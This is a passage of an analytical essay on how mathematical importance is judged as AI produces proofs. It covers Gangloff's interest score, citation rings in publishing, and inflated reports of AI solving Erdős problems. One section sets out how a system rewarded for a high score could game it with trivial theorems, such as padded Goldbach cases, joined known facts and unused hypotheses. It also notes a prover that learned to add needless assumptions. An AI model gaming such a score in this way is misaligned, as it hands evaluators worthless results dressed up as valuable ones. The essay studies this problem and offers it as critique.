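Gangloff also asked whether the people behind the three labels value different things. One shared set of weights gave an AUROC of 0.758 for marked theorems, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to that label. Subtracting the 0.5 that chance would give, the shared weights kept

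$$\frac{0.758-0.5}{0.783-0.5} \approx 0.91$$

of the signal. The figure was 99 per cent for listed theorems and 98 per cent for named ones. Separate weights for each subfield did no better than pooled ones. The shared weights favour a deep, broad proof that is long for its statement, with the hypotheses written out.

This is some evidence that interest isn't merely personal taste. To the extent that these features can predict the choices, nearly the same formula predicts them for all three groups of theorems. That doesn't mean people agree about 91 per cent of theorems, since the three groups barely overlap. Gangloff also warns that the people involved have a similar education, so they may have learned to value the same things.

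The formula did less well outside this setting. In Metamath, another formal library, weights fitted on Mathlib predicted Metamath's own list of 100 theorems almost as well as weights fitted on Metamath (0.769 against 0.778). But Metamath's results with everyday names are mostly elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and the Mathlib weights ranked these below other theorems more often than not (0.416). In ordinary research papers, where most of a proof's dependencies are implicit, features of the statement were barely better than chance at predicting which results authors put in their introductions (0.529).

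The features also worked poorly for definitions, reaching only 0.609 on those that Mathlib's files list as their main ones, compared with 0.677 for later use. This is a serious gap because, as Weatherall and Wolfson argued, finding the right definition can be the most important part of the work. The features also leave out a problem's history. Colton and colleagues remark that Fermat's Last Theorem could easily have ended up in a textbook appendix if it had not been so hard to prove.

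The judge in the table was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024 that is weak by current standards. It rated each statement from 0 to 9 without being given the theorem's name. When it was also given the proof, it roughly matched the features on marked and named theorems and beat them on listed ones. Gangloff suggests that the judge has information about which results people teach and survey, which no feature of a theorem's text captures.

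In 2025, Mishra and colleagues compared how language models, crowd workers and International Mathematical Olympiad competitors judged which mathematical problems are interesting. Many models broadly agreed with people, but most did not reproduce the spread of human opinion, and their reasons matched people's reasons only weakly. Gangloff sums this up by saying that language models do not robustly match human judgements of interest. An AUROC would not show the mismatch in reasons, because a judge can rank the right theorem first for the wrong reason. This mismatch starts to matter when someone writes theorems to suit the judge's reasons.

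### Trivial theorems that score well

The people who wrote Mathlib's theorems judged each one worth adding to the library, and they were not trying to raise Gangloff's score. A system rewarded for high scores could write very different theorems.

To get a high ratio of proof length to statement length, it could prove this:

> Every even number from 4 to 2,000 is the sum of two primes.

The proof can go through the cases one by one, starting with 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. That takes 999 lines, plus a check that each number used is prime. Changing 2,000 to 20,000 adds one digit to the statement and 9,000 lines to the proof, so the system can raise the ratio without limit. The theorem is worthless, since computers have already checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸. A proof that ran a verified search program would be far shorter, but the ratio depends on which proof the system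 submits.

Breadth is even easier to raise:

> The number 17 is prime, the sine function is continuous, some group with six elements is not commutative, and every finite graph has an even number of nodes of odd degree.

The proof cites one known fact from each of four subfields. Gangloff measures breadth by entropy. If a share $p_k$ of the results that a theorem uses comes from subfield k, its breadth is

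$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

This is 0 when everything comes from one subfield, 2 when four subfields contribute equally, and 3 when eight do. Supply is no obstacle either. Barkeshli and colleagues use statements joined by "and" as their "silliest example" of how fast provable statements multiply. Ten statements give roughly 100 pairs, those give 10,000 pairs of pairs, and the next round gives 100 million. (The dressed-up version of 1 + 1 = 2 gets its variety without any "and".)

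Combining features does catch both of these theorems. Gangloff gives weights for a smaller version of the score, which uses five features that three formal libraries share. The weights per standard deviation are 0.46 for depth, 0.34 for the length ratio, 0.30 for hypotheses, 0.16 for breadth and 0.09 for statement length. The features are percentiles, so the highest value is only about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which limits how much an enormous length ratio can add to the score.

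The list of Goldbach cases gains about 0.6 for its ratio. But it has no hypotheses, and its proof is shallow and stays within number theory. If it scores at the bottom of the range on those three features, it loses about 1.6, which leaves it well below an average theorem. The statement about 17, sine, groups and graphs gains from its breadth but loses on hypotheses and on its short proof, so it scores about average at best, even if one of its four facts is very deep.

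However, a system can raise all five features at once. It can join the Goldbach cases to the deepest theorems it can find in several other subfields, then add a few hypotheses that the proof never uses. If the longer statement lowers the length ratio, the system can extend the range of Goldbach cases until the ratio rises again. The resulting theorem would score about 2.3, the five-feature formula's maximum, and would still be trivial. The arithmetic system that kept proving 0 = 0 learned to add needless assumptions even though nobody rewarded it for the number of hypotheses.

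The full set of 15 features would be harder to game. It lowers the score of statements that a general language model predicts poorly, and such an odd mixture would probably be one of them. An LLM judge would probably give it a low mark too. But a system could generate thousands of less obvious mixtures and submit only the one that scored best, and Gangloff's figures don't show how reliable the score would be in that case.

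Filters can remove particular tricks. When HR conjectures that P and R together imply Q, it first tries to prove that P alone or R alone implies Q, which removes some needless hypotheses. A checker could also split a statement at each "and" and score the parts separately. Barkeshli and colleagues want a discovery system to detect whether a theorem is easy to prove from results it already has. That would catch the mixture of four known facts, but it could miss the Goldbach cases until someone added a verified search program to the library.

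The closest thing to a test of robustness is an experiment by Gangloff. A language model wrote dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of theorems that mathematicians had singled out, and an automated prover proved as many as it could. Features that measured how well a statement fitted the preceding text of its file easily distinguished the original, but only because people had written that text to lead up to it. Without those features, the score ranked the original first in 33 per cent of groups, compared with 21 per cent for a random choice.

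Even this small advantage came from the way the language model wrote the variants. When Gangloff fitted the weights without any special cases and then tested them on special cases, they scored the original higher in only 16 per cent of pairs. This test also left out the counts of a theorem's arguments, which reveal how a variant was made. The language model had only been asked to write dull variants, so a system trying to game the score should do better.

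Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could rank the theorems it proves by the shared weights and use other methods for definitions and close variants. That seems reasonable for deciding what to read first in a large archive, as long as nobody trains or rewards the program for scoring well.

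## How has importance been gamed in mathematics publishing?

For decades, universities and funders have used publication records to decide which mathematicians to hire and which research to fund. Journal editors want to know whether a paper is correct, new and interesting enough for their journal. Editors of selective journals often ask one or two experts for a quick opinion of the paper's importance before asking anyone to spend months checking the proof.

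Some journal will usually publish a correct, new theorem, so how interesting the theorem seems mostly determines which one. Docampo (2026), in *The Signal and the Noise*, counts 25 articles in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025, against 4,150 in *Mathematics*, a journal from the open-access publisher MDPI. The *Annals* is among the most prestigious journals in the field, and a committee with no time to read a candidate's papers can look at where they appeared. This shortcut works only if editors are selective, but a journal that charges authors for each article earns more by accepting more of them.

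Committees also count citations. The International Mathematical Union and the International Council of Industrial and Applied Mathematics set up a working group on the abuse of such counts, which published two reports in 2025. In the first, *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences*, Agricola, Heller and colleagues point out that mathematicians publish and cite less than most scientists, so a few extra citations can change a ranking. They think manipulating these statistics is probably the most significant kind of fraud in mathematics. False results are a bigger problem in experimental sciences, where readers have to trust the data. In mathematics, readers can check a proof, so importance is easier to fake than correctness.

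### Citation rings and split results

In a citation ring, or cartel, authors agree to cite one another whether or not the cited work is relevant. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a good paper in some field normally gets 5 citations in its first two years, and that 40 would put it in the top 1 per cent. Ten authors each publish four papers a year and add seven unneeded references to each. That makes

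$$10 \times 4 \times 7 = 280$$

extra citations a year. If they all go to eight papers from one university, each paper gets 35, which takes it from 5 to 40.

Eight such papers can be enough to lead a ranking. In Docampo's list for pure mathematics from 2020 to 2025, the top university had seven papers in the top 1 per cent, Princeton and Berkeley had four each, and Oxford had three. With numbers this small, a university could also come first by luck. In a field where a good paper gets 50 citations and the top 1 per cent starts at 400, the same ring could not get even one paper into the top 1 per cent.

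Every theorem in the ring's papers can be correct, since only the choice of references is dishonest. Docampo found a review article about removing carbon dioxide with polymer membranes that cited two mathematicians 55 times between them, though their most cited papers are about inequalities in functional analysis. The article cited them, for example, when stating that a membrane contactor is a suitable way to absorb the gas. No reader interested in membranes would need these references, but they don't prove that the two mathematicians asked to be cited.

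Another sign is that the same paper cites one author many times. Docampo divides an author's total citations by the number of articles that cite the author. This ratio is between 1.1 and 1.6 for 80 per cent of mathematicians with more than 20 papers. One author at a highly ranked institution had 316 citations from 57 articles, a ratio of about 5.5.

A simple search for pairs of authors who cite each other can miss a citation ring. Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026), in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, compared 9,431 pairs of authors across all fields, matching people who publish mainly in low-impact journals with equally productive people in high-impact ones. In the largest suspicious group they found, which had 23 authors, the outer members sent bursts of citations to a few central ones and received few in return. On average, authors in low-impact journals cited their co-authors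 6.7 times as often as those in high-impact journals. But the rates were only 0.4 and 0.06 per cent, so the difference is no reason to suspect most people who publish in low-impact journals. Spanakis and colleagues say that their labels describe positions in a network, not anyone's intentions.

An author without friends willing to cite them can pay for citations. Agricola and colleagues describe anonymous brokers who email researchers a list of papers and offer a fee for each citation, typically in cryptocurrency. One of their co-workers received such an offer in 2024. Paper mills sell whole papers, or a place on the list of authors. Some of what they sell is nonsense, because software that disguises copied text has turned phrases like "partial differential equation" into "halfway differential condition". A check for correctness would stop such a paper, but a sound paper with ten paid references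 would still pass.

An author can split one result into several papers, often called salami-slicing, without any accomplices. Suppose a proof has three steps and ten later authors use the theorem. If the proof appears as one paper, it gets 10 citations. If each step is a separate paper, the ten later authors have to cite all three, which makes 30 citations, and the second and third papers add three more by citing the earlier parts. The author's h-index, the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each, is then 3 instead of 1, although the mathematics is the same. Some proofs are long enough to deserve several papers, which makes the abuse hard to prove, and Agricola and colleagues class it as occasional poor practice rather than fraud.

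### What happened to the rankings

The data company Clarivate publishes an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers, based on how many of an author's papers are in the top 1 per cent by citations for their field and year. Its 2019 list named 89 mathematicians. Eleven of them gave their main affiliation as China Medical University in Taiwan, which has no mathematics programme, compared with three who gave Stanford.

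Edward Dunne, then executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, studied these 89 people in 2021. Agricola and colleagues report that only five had won any of 29 major prizes, which have had 636 winners in total. But the two groups work on different subjects, which weakens this evidence. None of the 89 worked in algebra or geometry, whereas algebraic geometry and number theory are the most common subjects among the prizewinners. The self-citation figures are stronger evidence. For the median researcher on Clarivate's list, 15.6 per cent of the references in their papers were to their own work. The median was 7.9 per cent for recent prizewinners and 7.0 per cent for the thousand most cited authors in the *Mathematical Reviews* database, so being widely cited does not by itself explain the high figure.

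Agricola and colleagues also give the share of citations to an author that come from the author, with medians of 12.9 per cent for Clarivate's list and 0.22 per cent for prizewinners. The second number is probably a mistake. Both of their measures count the same self-citations, but one divides them by the references an author gives and the other by the citations the author receives. A prizewinner with the median value on both measures would receive about 36 citations for every reference they gave, or 900 per paper if each paper had 25 references.

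Docampo's counts of papers in the top 1 per cent show how far the rankings moved. Michele Catanzaro reported on his work in *Science* in 2024. The table below uses figures from Docampo's talk in April 2026 and covers Stanford and the four universities with the most such papers in 2020–2024.

| University | 2000–2004 | 2010–2014 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 42 | 60 | 35 |
| China Medical University, Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 124 |
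| King Abdulaziz University, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 41 | 84 |
| Hangzhou Normal University, China | 0 | 3 | 67 |
| Huzhou University, China | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Fast growth is not proof of cheating, and mathematics in China and Saudi Arabia has really grown. But it is hard to think of an honest reason for a medical university to have more than three times as many of these papers as Stanford. There is a similar pattern among journals, with *Mathematics* publishing 229 articles in the top 1 per cent between 2023 and 2025, compared with 10 in the *Annals*.

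Universities have a reason to tolerate this, because the Shanghai world university ranking gives credit for Highly Cited Researchers. China Medical University fell from the top 300 in 2022 to the top 500 by 2024. Agricola and colleagues assume this was because Clarivate had stopped listing mathematicians.

In November 2023, Clarivate, which sells citation data, left mathematics out of its Highly Cited Researchers list (Clarivate, 2023). It explained that publication and citation rates in mathematics are so low that small increases distort the analysis, which makes the field more vulnerable to manipulation.

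Clarivate restored mathematics to its Highly Cited Researchers list in November 2025, as Retraction Watch reported in *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025). Clarivate now screens every field for excessive self-citation, citation within groups, retractions and implausibly high output, and it excluded 2,400 researchers that year. It also asked Docampo to run his algorithm on the mathematicians it had chosen, and his results agreed with Clarivate's.

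Docampo's algorithm gives a citation more weight if it comes from an influential place. Let the matrix A record how much each institution cites each journal, and B how much each journal cites each institution. The influence scores of institutions (v) and journals (w) then satisfy

$$w = A^{T}v, \qquad v = B^{T}w,$$

where the solution is the dominant eigenvector of the combined system. A journal scores well if influential institutions cite it, and an institution scores well if influential journals do. A ring inside obscure journals therefore passes its members very little. Docampo tested the method on 150 winners of prizes or major grants and 150 researchers with more than ten highly cited papers. Of the 100 people it ranked highest, 88 were from the first group, and of the 100 it ranked lowest, 95 were from the second.

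The method matches prize committees' choices much better than a raw count does. But prizewinners tend to work at famous institutions, which the formula rewards, so the test is partly circular. A good mathematician whose readers are mostly at little-known universities would also lose credit. Members of a ring could try to recruit someone at a famous university.

Screening for rings also does nothing about papers that many people cite sincerely for little reason. A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's article discusses a 2014 paper that proposed a new "fractional derivative", meaning a derivative whose order need not be a whole number. For positive t and an order α between 0 and 1, it defines the derivative as

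$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{f(t+\varepsilon t^{1-\alpha})-f(t)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Substituting $h = \varepsilon t^{1-\alpha}$ turns this into $t^{1-\alpha}$ times the limit of $(f(t+h)-f(t))/h$, which is the ordinary derivative. So for any differentiable function, the new derivative is $t^{1-\alpha}f'(t)$. According to the comment, the paper largely paraphrases basic calculus and had 2,831 citations in Clarivate's database in January 2026, up by 150 in two months. Nothing suggests that a citation ring produced these. The definition is easy, so other authors can redo known results with the new derivative, and each of them cites the original paper.

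The working group's second report, Agricola, Heller and colleagues' *How to Fight Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), recommends that institutions stop relying on such numbers and instead judge people by their best papers, which evaluators should read. This would remove most of the benefit of rings and salami-slicing. But reading papers takes far more expert time than looking up a number, and by 2026 experts had less time to spare.

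### Cheap proofs and crowded journals

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that submissions to journals on one platform grew by 17 per cent in 2025 and by 33 per cent in 2026. The smallest and least selective journals grew fastest. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* reports that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* have risen by 42 per cent since the release of ChatGPT, and that more than 30 per cent of its reviews now involve some AI. These figures aren't specific to mathematics, where the pressure on journals could be worse because producing a proof doesn't require a laboratory.

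A test from July 2026 suggests that AI can now do much of the ordinary work of mathematics. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, describes how Ronnie Cheng finished a specialist paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and gave the same project to an AI system called Danus before releasing the paper. Danus wrote an equivalent proof without having seen Cheng's. Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, says most research papers are of this type. Editors already struggled to find even one referee for some excellent papers, and he expects thousands of AI-written papers to break the refereeing system.

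AI systems can also find the problems. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, built a system that searches arXiv, the main repository for mathematics preprints, for unanswered questions and tries to answer them. They say these questions are often not central to a field, though answering them can tidy up the literature. They also had a model prove five results that specialists had chosen as serious problems, and then checked the proofs themselves. They published everything in one article, although they thought several of the five could have been separate papers. An author who wanted a longer publication list could have split them up with almost no extra work.

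The new rules mostly deal with honesty and carelessness. In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain invented references or other obviously AI-generated content, Semafor reported in *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). Many journal publishers require authors to declare any substantial use of AI and don't accept an AI system as a co-author. Such rules are hard to enforce. Agricola and colleagues cite an investigation by Alex Glynn across many fields that found undeclared AI use in highly respected publishers' journals.

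The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) asks professional societies to take the lead on rules for publishing and reviewing, including disclosure of tools and computing resources. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls the declaration an excellent starting point and quotes its principle that credit and responsibility should stay with people. These proposals seem sensible, but a trivial theorem with a correct proof, genuine references and full disclosure of AI use would satisfy all of them. Editors still have to judge whether a result is interesting, and they now have to do so for many more papers.

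How importance is judged matters most to young mathematicians. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) writes that the profession judges them by the open problems they have solved, and that a new AI model may soon do in minutes what takes a doctoral student four years. She reports that many are leaving the field.

In October 2026 the Royal Society held a meeting in London on these questions, with publishing and professional recognition on the agenda. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) reports that Ben Green, who convened the meeting with Jon Keating, opened by saying that a golden age was possible but "much of what we value is under threat". More than 750 people followed online. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) quotes the society's summary, which says the meeting brought together more than 300 mathematicians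 and others.

### Who should get credit, and for what?

Tao has described 2026 as a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) use his terms to explain that the old system of credit is failing because journals, careers and prizes developed around rewarding proofs when proofs were rare. Mathematicians disagree about what to reward instead.

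Guo (2026) proposes in *Evaluating mathematical merit* that anyone judging a paper as a human contribution should give no credit for any part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did that part by hand. The author would still get credit for choosing the problem, finding a decisive reformulation, creating concepts or organising a theory. Guo would apply the same standard to every paper, because nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from writing style.

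This would work well against mass-produced theorems, since neither the dressed-up version of 1 + 1 = 2 nor a thousand routine corollaries would get any credit. But tools improve. A proof that no tool could reproduce in June may be routine by December, so two committees could give the same paper very different credit. They could agree to use the tools available when the author submitted it, but then someone has to keep old models running and make sure they haven't seen the paper. Cheng could run a fair test only because the paper was still private. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries to make the tool succeed, which gives authors a reason to run a weak test and report that the tool failed.

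Being hard for AI is also a poor guide to importance. A long, ugly calculation about an object nobody studies might be beyond every current tool. A machine might meanwhile prove a famous conjecture from a one-line prompt, and the subtraction would leave its human author with almost nothing. Guo's rule is meant only for assessing authors, and that may be the right verdict on this one, but it doesn't help an editor decide whether the theorem deserves to be published.

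**Ending the theorem economy.** In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis argues that mathematicians give credit for the wrong things. By the profession's unwritten rules, he says, definitions earn nothing, exposition counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. His main example is his own career. He wrote a preprint about Garside categories, a topic in algebra, in which the hard part was finding two definitions, and the main theorem was easy after that. He never submitted the preprint to a journal. He then used one of the definitions to prove a well-known conjecture about reflection groups. That proof appeared in the *Annals* and permanently raised his standing, though he thinks the definitions were the better work.

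Guo's subtraction would probably give the same result, since a good tool could prove the easy theorem once it had the definitions. But rewarding definitions would create a new problem, because a definition can't be false and is therefore even easier to produce in bulk than a theorem. Gangloff's computed features were also worse at picking out important definitions than important theorems. The "fractional derivative" with 2,831 citations was a new definition too. Bessis's definition is more convincing largely because it helped to settle a conjecture that people already cared about. Mathematicians may therefore still need theorems as evidence that a definition is good, even if theorems stop being what the profession rewards.

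Others would judge people more directly. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want hiring to depend less on papers alone and more on talks, discussion and oral examination. Weinreich suggests that journals replace authorship with "co-ownership", which anyone could claim, even after publication, by showing that they fully understand a paper. He admits that this would take an immense amount of time, since explaining one paper in full can fill a graduate course. Talking to someone for an hour is a good way to find out whether they understand a proof, but it favours confident speakers and people who already know the examiners. Either method would still need a separate judgement of whether the paper was worth understanding, because someone can understand a trivial paper perfectly.

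Acuaviva and Acuaviva describe their five AI-generated proofs as meaningful contributions in their own right. On this view, a theorem that another mathematician can use is equally useful whether it came from a person, a machine or a lucky guess. This is hard to dispute as a claim about the theorem.

Goldberg's main complaint about AI-generated solutions is compatible with it. She says that the short counterexample that disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 teaches mathematicians very little, but the same would be true if a person had found it by luck. Weinreich argues instead that a paper certifies that its author practised mathematics and came to understand something, and that a paper written by AI certifies neither. This is a good argument against hiring someone because of such a paper, but it doesn't make the theorem less valuable. The two sides are partly answering different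 questions, because journals have always used acceptance both to judge the result and to reward its author.

Journals could try to judge results without regard to their origin and leave the assessment of people to others. But editors used to learn something about a result from its origin. Someone who spent two years on a problem had probably thought about whether it was worth two years, and had given up other problems to work on it. A system that tries every open question on arXiv doesn't have to give up one problem to work on another. An editor who receives one of its proofs therefore has a reason to ask how the system chose the question and how many others it tried, even if the answers don't affect the theorem's value.

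## Have reports of AI solving open problems overstated their importance?

For most AI-generated proofs, nobody outside the developer knows how the system came to work on the question or how many others it failed to answer. The problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, are an exception, because mathematicians have kept public records of AI systems' work on them. Erdős posed thousands of questions and offered money for answers to many of them, from $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars for problems he thought important or difficult. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to collect them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear up the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

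AI systems have since done a lot of this clearing up. Until May 2026, nearly all their successes were on the obscure problems, and announcements didn't always make that clear.

### What "open" means on a list of problems

When a headline describes an Erdős problem as "open for 50 years", the 50 years is the time since Erdős posed it. He may have posed it only once, in a paper few people read, and perhaps nobody has tried to solve it. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on Bloom's site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one.

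Erdős's questions are scattered over so many papers that people have answered some without knowing he had asked them. Two mathematicians settled problem 1089 with an offhand remark in 1981. Marshall Hall had even published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Terence Tao set up a public wiki to track AI work on these problems, where he warns that their difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude" and that no one has seriously studied many of the easier ones, according to The Decoder.

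In October 2025 this loose meaning of "open" led to a public mistake. Sawhney came across problem 339, which looked too easy to be unsolved, and ChatGPT pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how he and Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems. Some OpenAI staff announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. They withdrew the claim after Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

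Finding the ten references was useful, since professional mathematicians had looked for some of them and failed. The solutions were all correct, and the announcement was wrong only about whether they were new.

Tao's wiki separates these cases. Jiang and colleagues counted the problems in each of its categories, using data up to 30 June 2026, after which the wiki was no longer current. In this table, "AI alone" means that the wiki lists human involvement as not significant.

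| Category | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI alone, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI alone, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI alone, building on earlier work known beforehand | 37 |
| People and AI together | 116 |
| AI search of the literature | 77 |
| Formalising a statement or proof | 184 |
| Rewriting | 9 |
| Computation | 3 |

Adding these counts up would not give the number of problems solved by AI, because the categories overlap and include partial, incorrect and unverified results. The top two rows give a rough idea of how often a result that looked new wasn't. In about 81 cases, an AI system worked alone and nobody knew of earlier work. Someone later found comparable earlier work in 24 of them, or about three in ten. That share can still rise, because people may not have finished searching.

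### Seven hundred problems, and one of mild interest

The most informative record comes from Google DeepMind. For a week in December 2025, it ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's site. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers at each stage.

Aletheia's own checking step passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians then found fundamental errors in 137 of them, left 12 undecided and judged 63 to be technically correct. But only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 were valid arguments about a different, often trivial, reading of the problem.

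So about four out of five correct answers were worthless as solutions. Most of the misreadings came from terms with more than one standard meaning, because nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's site follows. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out of the problem statement. For problem 75, Aletheia solved a fairly hard question as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then pointed out that he had misstated the problem.

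Only five of the 13 meaningful answers seemed new, and three of those settled only one part of a multi-part problem. For another five problems, Aletheia found a published solution. For the remaining three, it produced its own solution, but people later found an earlier one. The count of new solutions had been as high as nine before the team finished checking the literature. Feng and colleagues warned that even five was an upper bound, and both Quanta Magazine and Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, now put the count at four.

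The team itself estimates that none of the five would make a research paper alone, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. It singles out problem 1051 as slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest.

Feng and colleagues have a convincing explanation for why AI-generated solutions so often turn out to be old. Human research rarely duplicates earlier work, they say, but many of these solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had found them. They think people probably found even the apparently new ones years ago and never published them because the results didn't seem important enough. If that is right, an unsuccessful literature search is much better evidence of novelty for a hard theorem than for an easy one.

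Problem 397 shows how easy a listed problem can be. A central binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n. The problem asks whether two products of such numbers can be equal in only finitely many ways, if no number appears twice. They can be equal in infinitely many ways. Take any whole number a from 2 upwards and let c = 8a² + 8a + 1. Then

$$\binom{2a}{a}\binom{4a+4}{2a+2}\binom{2c}{c}=\binom{2a+2}{a+1}\binom{4a}{2a}\binom{2c+2}{c+1}.$$

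This follows by cancellation, because going from n to n + 1 multiplies the central binomial coefficient by 2(2n + 1)/(n + 1). With a = 2, both sides have three factors, and the identity reduces to 6 × 924 = 20 × 70 × 3.96.

Aletheia found a simple counterexample in December, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a prover called Aristotle, later found the same one independently. Then somebody noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from the 2012 test China used to choose its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search of research journals would not have found it. Feng and colleagues checked Aletheia's logs and saw no sign that it had looked the answer up, but it may have absorbed the solution in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

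### When the question as written is not the question

Problem 728 is more favourable to AI. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. Erdős and his co-authors stated it vaguely. If b = n, the gap is a and both expressions equal a! n!. The condition then holds for every a, so the gap can be as large as anyone likes, and Erdős can't have meant to ask a question with such a trivial answer.

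On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced a Lean proof of one version of Erdős Problem #728. Aristotle had written the proof from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. People on Bloom's forum discussed what Erdős had intended and agreed to call the proof a partial result. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to the version they had settled on, in which a and b must both stay well below n and the gap grows like the logarithm of n. By 6 January Aristotle had produced a Lean proof of that version too. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls #728 the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by an AI system on its own.

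The forum handled this well. Before giving credit, it checked whether the first proof answered the intended question, and a volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions then searched for one and found none. Tao called the result a milestone for that reason, but noted that people had already proved similar results by similar methods. One of them, Carl Pomerance, soon wrote a note that extended his 2015 paper and gave slightly stronger bounds. AI systems then solved problems 729 and 401 by modifying the same argument, which added two problems to the solved list but hardly any new ideas.

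Formal statements don't remove this difficulty. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran another Google DeepMind agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean, and it proved nine. This was reported as "9 of 353 open Erdős problems". But two of the nine statements came from problem 12 and two from problem 741, so the nine covered only seven numbered problems. For two of those seven, the agent had settled a variant.

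One was a variant of problem 138, which concerns the van der Waerden numbers W(k). W(k) is the smallest number N such that any colouring of the numbers 1 to N in two colours contains k evenly spaced numbers of one colour. The main problem asks for a proof that W(k) grows faster than any exponential function. The agent proved that W(k + 1) − W(k) tends to infinity, which is also true of a sequence that grows as slowly as k². The other variant, of problem 26, was a generalisation that Erdős never posed.

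For two more of the nine, the agent's first proof led people to reword the question. Problem 125 is whether the sums a + b have positive density, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. If "density" means the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that are such sums, the answer is no if that share doesn't settle at a positive value. The corrected wording uses lower density, so a negative answer requires a proof that the share keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. The agent also solved this harder version.

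Here the literal reading did no lasting harm, because the team kept checking and the agent could answer the better question. The same thing happened with problem 57 on the mathematician Ben Green's list. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, and Green replied that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample for the complex case, and the agent proved that it worked. If Green hadn't been there to ask, the first answer could easily have been recorded as a solution.

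Mathematicians had already worked on at least one of the nine problems. Erdős and András Sárközy posed problem 12 in 1970, and several earlier papers had dealt with it.

### What reports of success leave out

In 2026 Tao pointed out that reports of AI solving open problems often leave out the failures, the costs, the amount of human help and the overlap with existing literature. Feng and colleagues published their full figures on his advice, so readers can see that 50 correct answers did not address the intended problem.

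Most reports don't include such figures. Tao's wiki has no count of the problems that people tried without success. Jiang and colleagues note that even Google's 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because some of the 13 are references to old papers and some of the 700 were not really open. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collected 717 records of open problems from papers that used AI. It labelled 510 of them fully resolved, but presents these as evidence about the claims people make, not as a definitive count of solved problems.

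OpenAI's release of October 2026 was much larger, with 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. OpenAI selected the manuscripts and grouped them into 372 families. A family can include a main theorem, its consequences and a second proof of the same result, so neither 722 nor 372 is the number of independent discoveries. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts because they shared a sign error.

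Costs are easy to understate too. Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the whole run would cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine proofs. The failed attempts probably cost more than the successful ones, because the agent kept trying for up to 3,000 rounds before giving up.

It can be hard to tell how much a human helped. Barreto and his friend Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to convince it that the problem was easier than it was. Someone has to know to do this, even though it isn't mathematical help. People on the forum also briefly believed that the final proof of problem 728 had used a human observation, until Barreto corrected them.

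AI solutions can also overlap with other people's unpublished work. In August, OpenAI released its model Astra's solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean certificates. Liu reports that researchers in the field then raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. The certificates can't resolve this because they only verify that the proofs are correct.

Readers also can't always rely on the ratings of significance that accompany a result. For QED, a system that writes proofs, the ratings came from mathematicians who had collaborated on the project. Collaborators often understand the problem better than anyone else, but they also have a reason to think that it matters. A low rating from people with a stake in the result is more convincing, as when Google's team compared some of its five new solutions to exercises.

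### The major proofs of 2026

Many reports up to the spring of 2026 overstated the importance of what AI had solved. It would be a mistake to assume the same of later work, because AI no longer proves only minor results.

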